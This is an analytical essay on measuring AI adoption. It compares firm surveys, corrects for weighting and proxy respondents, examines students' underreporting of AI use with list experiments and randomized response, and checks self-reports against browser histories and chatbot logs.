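The Census Bureau's main figure counts every firm equally, so a café with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. The Atlanta Fed reports an employment-weighted share, in which each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. Since large firms use AI more, employment weighting produces a higher figure from the same answers.

The table combines Allen's distribution of firms and workers with Willison's averages of the Census data to October 2026. The rate for the smallest class is the simple average of the rates for the four classes within it.

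| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

To get either average, multiply the rate in each class by its share and add the results:

By firms: 0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

By workers: 0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

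Weighting adds 11 points here. It could not raise the figure to 78%, because a weighted average cannot exceed the highest rate in it, and that rate, for the largest firms, is 41%.

These classes are broad, and a firm with 10,000 employees probably uses AI more than one with 300. Bonney and colleagues had the individual responses, so they could weight more precisely. They found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the employment-weighted rate was only 60% to 70%.

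The same test works in the other direction. Without weights, the Atlanta Fed's figure falls from 78% to 69%. But its sample also contains far more large firms than the economy does: 27% of the firms that responded have at least 250 employees, compared with 0.9% of all firms. To allow for this, let a be the rate among firms with fewer than 250 employees and b the rate among larger ones. If size within each group made no difference, the two published figures would give two equations:

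0.726a + 0.274b = 69.4

0.439a + 0.561b = 78

The solution is about 61% for a and 91% for b. Because 99% of firms have fewer than 250 employees, the rate for all firms would also be about 61%. This rough estimate would be lower if AI use also rises with size among the smaller firms, although Allen describes the rates in the two smallest size classes as comparatively similar.

Allen considers differences in sampling and units of analysis the most important source of variation between the surveys. That explanation fits the 23-point gap between the Census Bureau and the RPS fairly well, since weighting closes 14 points, but it does not fit the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau and the Atlanta Fed. Weighting the Census data closes 14 of those 60 points, and adjusting the executives' answers instead closes about 17, so either adjustment leaves roughly three quarters of the gap.

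The Census figure is also too low to be consistent with the RPS. Every employee who uses AI works for a firm where somebody uses AI, so the employment-weighted share of firms using AI should be at least as high as the share of workers using it. But the share of firms was 32% in the Census data, while the share of workers was 41% in the RPS. Counting only workers who had used generative AI in the previous week lowers the RPS figure to 35%, still above the Census figure.

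The two surveys cover slightly different groups, since the RPS includes government employees and the self-employed. Workers' answers also vary between surveys. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study involving Gallup in which only 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. The Census figure for firms is similar, but it should be well above the share of workers, because in most firms that use AI, many employees do not.

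### How much use makes a firm a user?

One employee who asks a chatbot a question has, in a literal sense, made the firm an AI user. Suppose that each worker has the same probability q of using AI, independently of colleagues. In a firm with n workers, the probability that at least one of them uses it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In late 2025, 12% of workers in the RPS used generative AI every day. If each worker independently had a 12% chance of being a daily user, a firm with three workers would have a 32% chance of containing at least one. The chance would be 72% for a firm with ten workers and more than 99% for a firm with 50. These figures are too high because use is concentrated in certain occupations and companies, but they show why large firms are so likely to qualify as AI users if any use counts.

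An executive applying this literal standard could therefore correctly answer "yes" where a Census respondent in a similar firm answers "no". Allen suggests that Census respondents may still read the question as asking about substantial use, because for two years the Bureau asked about production. This is plausible, since staff tend to use the previous form as a guide, but the effect should fade because the Bureau replaces its whole sample every year.

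*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including the American sample. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The executives answered questions about their own use before questions about their firm's. Bick and colleagues suspect that this order may have led executives to confuse the two, since someone who has just reported using a chatbot could easily count it as use by the firm. Reversing the order for a random half of the sample would show how much it matters.

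### The manager as a proxy respondent

All the firm surveys rely on a proxy respondent, but their instructions on who that should be differ. The Census Bureau does not say who should answer its AI question. Eurostat asks for a decision-maker with major responsibility for information technology, or the managing director or owner in a smaller firm, and rules out people who only do accounting. Yet financial reporting staff handled most government forms at the companies Willimack and Nichols visited.

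Census respondents can answer "do not know", and about 10% to 11% did so in late 2025. The Bureau's published rate is the share of all respondents who said "yes", so "do not know" counts the same as "no". If the firms that answered "do not know" used AI as often as the others, the rate would rise from 18% to about 20%. If all of them used it, the rate would be about 29%. Respondents who admit they don't know therefore cannot account for the gap between the Census rate and the executives' answers.

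Respondents who wrongly answer "no" are a greater concern, because nothing in the data identifies them. According to Allen, Census researchers believe that most poorly informed respondents choose "do not know". If the executives' 78% were the correct employment-weighted rate and nobody falsely reported AI use, the Census survey would have a sensitivity of 41% (32/78), meaning it missed more than half of AI-using firms, weighted by employment. Respondents' ignorance of their firms' AI use seems unlikely to produce that many wrong answers when everyone can choose "do not know".

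The comparison is more direct in Germany, where Yotzov and colleagues found that 65% of firms used AI, against 26% in the Eurostat survey. The two surveys used similar lists of technologies, and Bick and colleagues found large gaps for every type they could compare. The executive survey weights firms by employment and may over-represent large firms, which explains some of the difference. But Eurostat's respondents should know at least as much about a firm's software as a chief executive does, so the result is evidence against the idea that government surveys find low rates mainly because the wrong person answers them.

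Better evidence on proxy answers comes from households. In the department store study discussed earlier, respondents left out far more of the car supplies and servicing, which someone else in the household often bought, than of the furniture and major appliances. A proxy can therefore miss a large share of what other people do, even within one household. How much a proxy misses depends on whether they were involved, and managers are probably more involved in buying a company-wide AI system than in an employee's decision to paste an email into a chatbot.

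The available checks on firms' answers are indirect. Bick and colleagues found that countries and industries with more AI use among workers also have more among firms, which suggests that managers' answers track real differences in use. But the correlation would be just as strong if managers everywhere missed half of the use, so it is weak evidence about the level of use. The RPS and the Census Bureau draw separate samples, so researchers cannot compare a manager's answer with those of the manager's own staff. A matched survey of managers and their staff would give a direct estimate of sensitivity, at least for the use that employees are willing to admit.

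### Does use that managers don't know about still matter?

Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that a good deal of employees' AI use happened without management's knowledge or approval, which is often called "shadow AI". Allen doubts that shadow AI is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, since executives themselves now report high rates of AI use. The St. Louis Fed likewise attributes most of the gap between workers and firms to how the surveys ask about AI, not to employers being unaware of its use.

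The argument for taking hidden use more seriously is that an executive who knows about some AI use may not know about all of it. High rates among executives are also weak evidence of what the less senior people who may fill in Census forms know. Bonney and colleagues found that AI spreads both from the top down and from the bottom up, and that workers sometimes use it where the firm has not formally adopted it. Their 23% includes only use that the respondent knew about, so any hidden use would be additional.

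Both views can be right, because they concern different measurements. Once a firm has an official AI system, "yes" is the correct answer to whether it uses AI, even if its manager is unaware of other AI use by employees. As more firms adopt AI officially, hidden use therefore has less effect on estimates of the share of firms that use it. Hidden use can still distort estimates of how many employees use AI, how often and for what. An unapproved tool could also cause an incident that management never traces to AI, so an accurate adoption rate does not guarantee accurate incident reports.

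Surveys of employees can still undercount AI use, even when employees feel no pressure to overstate or hide it. Some AI is built into other products, such as the summaries above search results, and people may not think of it as AI. Bick and colleagues therefore regard their estimates from workers as a lower bound.

### Payment records

Payment records do not depend on a manager's memory or reading of a question. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, calculates an index of AI adoption from its customers' payments to AI companies. In September 2026, more than half of the businesses in the index paid for an AI product or service, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Census figure for that month was about 24%.

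Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and companies that choose this kind of spending software may also be quicker to buy AI. The gap between the Ramp and Census figures therefore does not show that the Census Bureau missed half of all AI users. Weighting the index by firm size and industry could correct for some of the difference between Ramp's customers and other firms, but not for a greater interest in new technology than other firms of the same size and industry have.

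The St. Louis Fed points out that the records also miss free tools and AI built into other software. An employee's personal subscription would not show up either, unless the company paid for it. But a firm may keep paying for a product nobody uses. The index could therefore be too low or too high even for Ramp's own customers.

Payment records would be more useful as a check on individual answers. If some of Ramp's customers also answered the Census survey, researchers could count how many firms that paid for AI said they had not used it. Some of those "no" answers would be correct, because a firm may pay for AI without having used it in the last two weeks. Researchers could settle most of these cases by calling the people who hold the licenses.

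## Social desirability: students and staff who understate or overstate AI use

People who understand a survey question and know the answer can still answer falsely because they would rather not give the true answer. The best-known evidence of this in AI surveys comes from students, who may be punished for using AI and may also be embarrassed about it.

For *Underreporting of AI Use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the figure they gave for their peers was about 90%. In the 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas said the most common answer about students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for a "representative friend" was four to five days.

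This method, called indirect questioning, is based on the premise that people who won't admit to something themselves have less reason to hide that their friends do it. According to the University of Chicago, the researchers reasoned that respondents and their peers belong to the same population, so answers about themselves and about their peers should give the same number on average.

The researchers showed both percentages to a separate group of undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap in their own words. The group had 98 students, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Some wrote that admitting to AI use meant admitting to being lazy or unable to do coursework independently, and one thought that students feared expulsion. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for the gap. Imas thinks the true rate was much closer to 90%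 than to 60%, though he acknowledges that the researchers had no record of actual use.

The second survey is weaker evidence than the first because its respondents were explaining other people's answers, and nobody could check whether they had hidden their own AI use. Interviews in other studies do suggest that the shame is real. The 23 college students in *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it* (2026) described a stigma that leads people to hide their AI use. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, used fellow students as interviewers because the researchers expected people to hold back in front of faculty. But interviews cannot show how many students would give a false answer in an anonymous survey.

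### What could explain a 30-point gap?

Students may understate their own use, overestimate their peers' use, or both. If no non-users claim to use AI, the reported share is the true share multiplied by the question's sensitivity, which is the proportion of users who report their use. Each possible true share therefore implies a different amount of concealment. In a sample of 338, about 135 students would have said "no".

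| True share of users | Users who admit it | Users among the 135 who said "no" | Error in the 90% figure for peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0 | 30 points too high |
| 75% | 80% | 51 | 15 points too high |
| 90% | 67% | 101 | None |

The survey fits all three rows equally well, but a small record check could tell them apart. If researchers examined the chatbot accounts and browsing records of 40 randomly chosen students who had said "no", they should find about 0, 15 or 30 users, depending on the row. The check would tend to undercount users, because it would miss use on other devices and students with something to hide might refuse to take part.

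The gap may also depend on how the students understood the question about peers. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student used AI, which differs from an estimate that 90% of students used it. If 60% of students used AI and everybody knew this, every respondent could correctly say that the average student used it, and the figure would be 100%. Respondents who judged by their own acquaintances would produce a lower figure. If each of them thought of 41 randomly chosen students and said "yes" when most of the 41 used AI, a true share of 60% would lead about 90% of respondents to say "yes", even if they all answered honestly and judged their 41 correctly.

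This explanation accounts less well for the number of days. If 40% of students never used AI, the median student would be a light user, and well-informed respondents would not have said that a representative friend used it four to five days a week. So there was probably some real error, either in what students said about themselves or in what they believed about others.

People often overestimate how common a behavior is among their peers. The Hechinger Report points out that students often do this with heavy drinking and drug use. AI use is also easier to notice than non-use, since a chatbot open on a laptop is visible across a classroom. For students to perceive a true share of AI users of 60% as 90%, each user would have to be six times as noticeable as each non-user.

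In *Are they just delegating?*, Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) surveyed German university students and teachers, offering bonuses for accurate guesses about how much the other group used AI. Both groups guessed too high, but the researchers judged accuracy against the other group's self-reports. If teachers understated their use, a student who guessed correctly would have counted as overestimating it.

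Direct questions have produced high rates of reported AI use at other universities. The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives* reports that 87.5% of 326 surveyed Harvard undergraduates said they used generative AI. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which 84% of students said they used it at least once a week. These results make a true rate near 90% believable for the students Ling and colleagues surveyed, but they also show that many students will admit to using AI when asked directly.

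Imas expects the shame to fade within a few years. That would make surveys overstate the growth in AI use. If true use stayed at 90% while the share of users who admit it rose from 67% to 90%, reported use would climb from 60% to 81%.

### Bias in studies with records

The table shows some of the results that Bursztyn and colleagues collected in their *Social Desirability Atlas*.

| Behavior | Actual | Reported when asked directly |
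|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion by Ugandan firms | 43% | 9% |
| Cheating on a self-graded test | 61% | 27% |
| Smoking among female soldiers | 26% | 19% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% |
| Ever failing a class | 30% | 29% |
| Completing tertiary education | 37% | 43% |
| Returning money received by mistake | 32% | 65% |

People understated the first five behaviors, which are embarrassing or illegal, and overstated the last two, which are admirable. Random mistakes would not produce such a consistent pattern. If 90% of the students in Ling and colleagues' survey used AI, the reported share was two thirds of the true one. That shortfall would not be unusual, since it is larger than the one for smoking during pregnancy but smaller than the one for cheating on the test. But reported shares range from about a fifth of the true share for tax evasion to nearly all of it for failing a class,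 so there is no typical correction to apply to AI use.

The *Atlas* distinguishes three reasons people distort their answers. They may fear a penalty such as a fine or expulsion, worry about what others will think, or not want to admit something to themselves. Hiding a person's answer from the researcher is a remedy for the first two reasons but not the third.

### The list experiment

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. A random half see only harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

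Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. The control group of 457 students saw four harmless statements, for example that they had received a top mark or planned to take a summer course. Another 467 students saw a fifth statement, that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The averages were 1.821 and 2.058:

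2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237

An estimated 23.7% of students had cheated with ChatGPT, but only 9.6% of the control group said they had when the researchers later asked them directly.

The list experiment protects students' privacy, but its estimate is less precise because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. The standard error is 6.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%. A direct question to the same 924 students would have had a standard error of about 1.4 points, assuming everyone answered honestly. The list experiment would have needed about 24 times as many students to match that.

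The 14-point gap between the two methods is only just statistically significant. Adjusting for students' characteristics and their school lowers the list estimate to 20.4% and the gap to 10.8 points, and by the same calculation the smaller gap is not significant at the 5% level. Results for subgroups are even less reliable, and the published differences imply an impossible cheating rate of about −10% among newly enrolled women.

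Nguyen and Goto found no gap for a third group, whose list included a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. The list produced an estimate of 21.6%, compared with 22.5% from the direct question. One explanation is that the university punishes cheating, with expulsion for repeat offenders, but cannot easily punish an intention to cheat. If so, fear of punishment mattered more than shame. The study also asked about cheating, which is much more sensitive than ordinary AI use, so a gap found for cheating may not appear when students are asked whether they use AI at all.

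### Randomized response

In a randomized response survey, each respondent flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer the sensitive question truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" regardless. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it.

Suppose 20 out of 100 people say "no". About 50 people should have got heads, and all the "no" answers came from them, so the other 30 of those 50 must have answered "yes" truthfully. The estimate is 30/50, or 60%. In general, if n is the share of people who say "no", the estimated share with the sensitive trait is

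p = 1 − 2n

The method fails if people ignore the coin. If ten people who got tails refuse to say "yes" to something they haven't done, there will be 30 "no" answers, and the estimate will drop from 60% to 40%.

Many people also distrust the procedure. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, which Bursztyn and colleagues cite, fewer than 23% of participants trusted it to make them fully anonymous, although more than 79% said they had understood the instructions. In the study of the self-graded test, 55% of the people assigned to randomized response had cheated, but the method produced an estimate of only 3%, compared with 27% from direct questioning. It did better in a Dutch study of people known to have committed social security fraud, where 43% to 49% admitted it under randomized response and 25% did in ordinary face-to-face interviews.

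### A higher estimate may not be more accurate

The method that finds the most of an embarrassing behavior may not be the most accurate, though researchers often assume it is. A study of Ugandan tax evasion (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) shows why. Direct questions found evasion at 9% of firms, a list experiment at 20%, and randomized response at 30%. The true rate was 43%, so randomized response looks the most accurate.

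But the *Atlas* also gives the rates of false answers for each method. Applied to 1,000 firms, 430 of which evaded tax, they imply the following:

| | Direct question | List experiment | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders counted as evaders | 65 | 108 | 151 |
| Honest firms counted as evaders | 29 | 91 | 154 |
| Total counted | 93 | 199 | 304 |

Randomized response correctly identifies 86 more evaders than the direct question, but it also wrongly counts 125 more honest firms as evaders. So more than half of the improvement in the total comes from new mistakes, probably because the instructions confused people. The share of firms classified correctly falls from 60% to 57%.

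None of the three methods would be much use for comparing groups of firms, because with these error rates a real difference of 10 percentage points in tax evasion would appear as about one point. Firms probably conceal AI use much less than they conceal tax evasion, since using AI is usually legal.

The same caution applies to the Vietnamese result. Nguyen and Goto checked for several known problems with list experiments, such as the sensitive statement changing how students answered the others. But they had no record of who had cheated, so they could not tell whether the higher estimate came from more honest answers or from miscounting.

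### Anonymity and self-administration

A simpler remedy is to let people answer alone, online and anonymously. *Early Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Computing Education* (2024) used this approach to survey computer science students at an American university. The survey collected no identifying information, asked for only two personal details, and used a separate form for a prize draw. The paper still lists as a primary limitation that students might hide behavior that looked like cheating.

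Removing the interviewer seems to help a little. In a Norwegian experiment in the *Atlas*, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online. In the Dutch fraud study, fewer people admitted fraud on a computer (19%) than to an interviewer (25%), but only 47 people used the computer, so the difference could easily be chance. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that stressing anonymity too much can signal that a question is dangerous. The Hechinger Report describes Ling and colleagues' survey as anonymous, so if Ling and colleagues are right, anonymity did not solve the problem there.

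### Staff and managers

At work, the bias could run in either direction. Imas suggests that people whose employers encourage AI may overstate their use, in which case they would report more use for themselves than for their colleagues. He offered no data for this conjecture.

Surveys that found unapproved use give somewhat more support to the idea that employees hide AI use where it is stigmatized or banned. But if employees reported that use in the surveys, they were hiding it from their managers, not from researchers. The finding therefore suggests that a company's own survey would underestimate AI use, but it is weaker evidence about independent surveys.

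Leaders who want their company to look modern may overstate its AI use, but this is unproven. The high rates that executives reported in the Atlanta Fed's survey could reflect overstatement, or they could reflect differences from other surveys in questions and samples. Nobody has checked the executives' individual answers against records.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a study of eleven teams in a software company that illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether people understate or overstate their AI use. The company commissioned the study. One member of staff interviewed volunteers by video call between July and September 2026, typing in their answers and sometimes condensing them. The calls were not recorded, and respondents never checked the interviewer's notes. Of the 65 people who answered the standard questionnaire, 36 gave a score of 4 or 5 for how often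 they used AI, where 5 meant most working days.

An employee might reasonably guess that a company paying for such a study wants to hear about AI use, and overstate their own. But 59 of the 65 participants, including 31 of the 36 frequent users, said they were unaware of any AI policy or unclear about its details. Someone who doesn't know whether their AI use is allowed has a reason to understate it in front of a colleague. Verì does not estimate the direction of any bias, and the study provides no way to do so.

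The answer options may have added to the problem. The policy question offered "Yes, and follows it", "Aware but unclear on details" and "Not aware of any policy". An employee who knew the policy and broke it could not answer truthfully, and the safest choice was to claim not to know of any policy. Some of the 59 may have done so. The frequency scale also had no separate option for people who never used AI, because its lowest score meant "Rarely".

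A company could test the direction of the bias by giving all its staff the same questionnaire and randomly assigning half to reply to their employer and half to an outside researcher who passes on only the totals. Higher reported use in the outside group would suggest that staff hide AI use from the employer, while lower reported use would suggest that they exaggerate it. The test would not detect people who mislead themselves, since they would give the same answer to both.

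## AI use checked against browser histories and software logs

Logs, which computer systems record automatically, can reveal errors in survey answers about AI use, whether people forgot their use, hid it or misled themselves about it. Researchers have rarely compared logs with survey answers for AI, and most who tried had answers from one group of people and logs from another.

Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, describes the main exception. Emily McKinley and three colleagues obtained up to 90 days of browser history from 499 university students and 455 members of the public, more than 14 million website visits in all. Visits to a list of well-known AI sites made up 1% of the students' visits on average and 0.44% of the public's. These shares understate the time people spent on AI, because a single visit to ChatGPT can contain a long conversation.

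The researchers also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. The correlation between their answers and their browser histories was only 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 455 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.41.

In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that compared people's reports of their digital media use, including phones and social media, with logs of that use. The average correlation was 0.38. The reports were rarely accurate, and people overstated their use in some studies and understated it in others.

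### Weak correlations and biased averages

A correlation of 0.33 does not show whether people report too much AI use or too little. The table lists five invented people who each used AI on 2 to 10 days last month, with two sets of answers they might have given.

| | Days in the log | Answers if everyone halves the number | Answers if people guess badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
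| Person B | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Person C | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Person D | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Person E | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with the log | | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The first set of answers puts everyone in the correct order but understates AI use by half. In the second set, every individual answer is wrong, but the errors cancel out and the average is correct.

A government estimating total AI use mainly needs self-reports to be accurate on average. A weak correlation between reported and actual use is a bigger problem for anyone studying who uses AI or what effect it has. If people's errors are random and their reports correlate with actual use at 0.33, a true correlation of 0.6 between AI use and output would appear in a survey as about 0.2 (0.6 × 0.33).

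The correlation of 0.33 probably understates the accuracy of people's answers, because the browser histories were also incomplete, covering Google Chrome but not phone apps. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation between the measures is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. So if the Chrome histories correlated at 0.7 with people's total AI use, the answers would have correlated with it at 0.47 (0.33/0.7).

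### Donated ChatGPT logs

In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) looked at what people do with AI as well as how much they use it. He recruited people through a company intranet and his Instagram account, and 93 started his survey. At the end of the survey, he invited them to export and upload their ChatGPT histories, and 24 did. He compared these 24 logs with the answers of 24 survey respondents.

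Some of the 24 respondents may also have donated logs, but nobody can tell how many. All the log donors had come through the survey, but Voncken kept no link between their logs and their answers, to protect their privacy. If he had picked the 24 respondents at random from the 93, about six would also have been log donors. Without that link, the study can compare the two groups as a whole but cannot show whether any one person answered correctly.

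The groups had similar amounts of use. Their sessions per day and minutes per session overlapped, though the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because groups of 24 are too small to reveal a moderate difference. Voncken also excluded gaps in use of more than five days when he calculated a typical day from the logs, which can only have raised the logged figure.

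The survey and the logs differed much more on kinds of use. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, while the share who typically wrote one short sentence was 42 points lower. Errors in processing the logs are unlikely to explain this difference, because counting words is simple.

The logs also showed more kinds of task per person than the survey did, with a median of four against two. The log figure is doubtful because software sorted the prompts into tasks. In a check of 100 prompts against a human rater's labels, the software gave 63 a correct label. It labeled about 13 as brainstorming, but only 3 of those were. Voncken counted a task for a donor if it accounted for at least five prompts and at least 10% of that person's total, so mislabeling alone could have added brainstorming to many people's lists.

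### Small uses that people overlook

If people mostly remember their longer prompts, surveys will miss quick uses of AI, much as households in the 1960s forgot small repair jobs. An experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. Participants each did four short tasks and could use a chatbot for any of them. A separate sample saw the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

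People used AI on 47% of tasks, compared with a predicted 33%. The gap was wider for easy tasks (38% actual, 20% predicted) than for harder ones (57% and 46%). For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% did.

This experiment was about predicting AI use, and remembering it may be easier than predicting it. The people predicting were also answering a question about what they would prefer, without a chatbot in front of them. Still, someone who would not expect to ask a chatbot to add two numbers may also not think of having done so when a survey asks about AI use. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but could have by asking their participants a week later how many of the four tasks they had used AI for.

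### What developers notice about their work

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, compared developers' perceptions with telemetry, which is log data that software sends back to its maker. The telemetry came from JetBrains code editors and covered two years of work by 800 developers, half of whom used AI. In the telemetry, AI users wrote more code, deleted much more, relied more on code from outside sources and switched contexts more often.

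The researchers also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI. The developers reported becoming more productive but seeing little change in other aspects of their work.

The comparison does not establish whether developers notice how AI changes their work. The 62 developers surveyed came from a separate panel, and only 67 of the 1,231 people invited had completed the survey. The telemetry was anonymous, so nobody could check whether the surveyed developers deleted more code than before. Some questions also asked about things that an editor cannot record. The survey defined context switching as moving between tasks or thought processes, whereas an editor can detect only that a developer has changed windows.

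Of the 62 developers surveyed, 42 used ChatGPT and 23 used JetBrains' own assistant. A developer who asked ChatGPT for code in a browser and pasted it into the editor could easily look like a non-user in the editor's telemetry.

### Logs that disagree with each other

Logs from chatbot companies cover far more people, but they can be a poor guide to which tasks people use AI for at work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers in the Real-Time Population Survey the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used generative AI for. They compared the results with the mix of tasks in chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Voss (2026) reports in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* that the survey's correlation was 0.34 with Anthropic's data, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's.

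These are correlations across tasks, so a low value means that the sources differ on which tasks are common. It doesn't show that workers answered wrongly. The three companies' logs also differed from one another, with every correlation below 0.4.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how companies classify chats. The classification software has the text of a conversation but usually not the user's occupation. If a lawyer asked for help with a contract, the survey would count this as drafting legal documents, while the software might record it as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

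Voss concludes instead that chat logs miss management work. Directing an organization's operations made up 4.1% of the AI uses in the survey but 0.0% in the OpenAI and Microsoft logs. Misclassification could explain this too, since a manager who asks a chatbot to rewrite a staff schedule may seem to be editing. The survey is probably the better source on what workers use AI for, because they know why they opened the chatbot.

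### Correcting a survey with a sample of logs

Logs are more useful for checking a simple yes-or-no answer. Suppose that 2,000 people answer a survey and 40% say they use AI. The researchers then obtain complete logs from 200 of them. The logs show that 100 of the 200 use AI, of whom 75 had said so, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. Of the 100 non-users, 95 had correctly said "no", so the specificity is 95%. The correction formula introduced earlier then gives the true share:

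p = (p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 50%

The formula is useful when the people with logs are not typical of everyone surveyed. In this example, the 200 logs alone show that half of people use AI. But if researchers deliberately collected more logs from programmers than from cleaners, the share of AI users in the logs would be too high. The sensitivity and specificity could still be right for the whole survey, provided that programmers and cleaners answer equally accurately.

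The result depends heavily on the sensitivity, which researchers have to estimate from the AI users in the log sample. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of those users, assuming that 75% of them said "yes", the reported share is 40%, and the specificity is 95%.

| AI users with logs | 95% range for sensitivity | Corrected share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 58% to 92% | 66% to 40% |
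| 100 | 67% to 83% | 57% to 45% |
| 400 | 71% to 79% | 53% to 47% |

With logs from 24 users, the number who donated them in the Delft study, the corrected share could be anywhere from 40% to 66%. Sampling error from the 2,000 survey answers adds only about three points in either direction, so money for a larger survey would be better spent on collecting more logs.

The estimate also becomes less stable as the sensitivity falls. The corrected share would be 78% at a sensitivity of 50%, and 100% at a sensitivity of 40%. Any lower sensitivity would give an impossible share of more than 100%. Specificity causes a similar problem where AI use is rare. If only 4% of people in an industry said "yes", a specificity of 95% would make the corrected share negative.

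The formula also assumes that the logs are complete. Suppose that the logs of the same 200 people miss a fifth of the AI users, because those people use AI only on their phones, and that this has nothing to do with how they answered. Of the 80 users whom the logs do show, 60 said "yes", so the sensitivity is still 75%. But the other 20 users now look like non-users, and 15 of them said "yes". Together with the five real mistakes, that makes 20 false "yes" answers among 120 apparent non-users, and the specificity seems to be 83%. The formula then gives

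p = (0.40 + 0.833 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.833 − 1) = 40%

The formula estimates the share of people whose AI use would appear in a log. Here that estimate happens to equal the share who said "yes", so the correction does not change the result.

### What usage logs leave out

The logs have gaps besides phone use. A browser history records visits to AI websites, but it does not show whether a page of search results included an AI summary or whether someone used an assistant inside a word processor. The word processor's maker can log use of the assistant, but only in its own product. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), for example, analyzed 105,000 conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from one week in February 2026. It excluded schools, universities, and data under Microsoft's EU restrictions.

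OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT excluded business, enterprise and education customers, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic*. The study also excluded people who were not logged in, were under 18 or had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. Lawyers worried about confidentiality might well opt out, so the study could understate legal work.

An employer's own logs have the opposite gap, because they can cover the company's official AI system but not an employee's personal account on a phone. Employees who want to hide their AI use have a reason to choose the phone. Adding up logs from several AI companies can count the same person more than once, because one person may have an account with each. OpenAI notes that its own count of users could be slightly too high because some people have more than one account.

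Most independent researchers need people's consent to see their logs, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. In the Delft study, 80 people finished the survey, 51 looked at the upload page and 24 uploaded a file. If 30% of the AI users who report their use honestly agreed to share their logs, but only 10% of those who deny it did, then researchers surveying 1,000 AI users, 750 of them honest, would get logs from 225 honest users and 25 deniers. The estimated sensitivity would be 90% instead of 75%, and the corrected share of AI users in the example above would be 41% instead of 50%.

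Public collections of chats are even more selective samples. WildChat, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analyzes, contains more than a million conversations from people who used a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. Users had to agree twice to let their conversations be collected and released. Few people would paste a confidential company document into such a chatbot, so office work probably makes up a smaller share of WildChat than of chatbot use in general.

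### Can outsiders check the companies' figures?

AI companies hold much larger logs and publish their own analyses of them. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, an August 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, researchers complain that the companies release only the data they want people to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said there was "no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which has combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. The conversations come, with consent, from 5,000 people who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

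Outsiders can compare the Observatory's conversations with the companies' reports, but a difference between the two would not prove that a company had hidden anything. The Observatory's conversations are older on average, and its users had agreed to share them. It is more suspicious when the companies' reports leave out a topic entirely. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent company reports on AI use do not mention erotic content.

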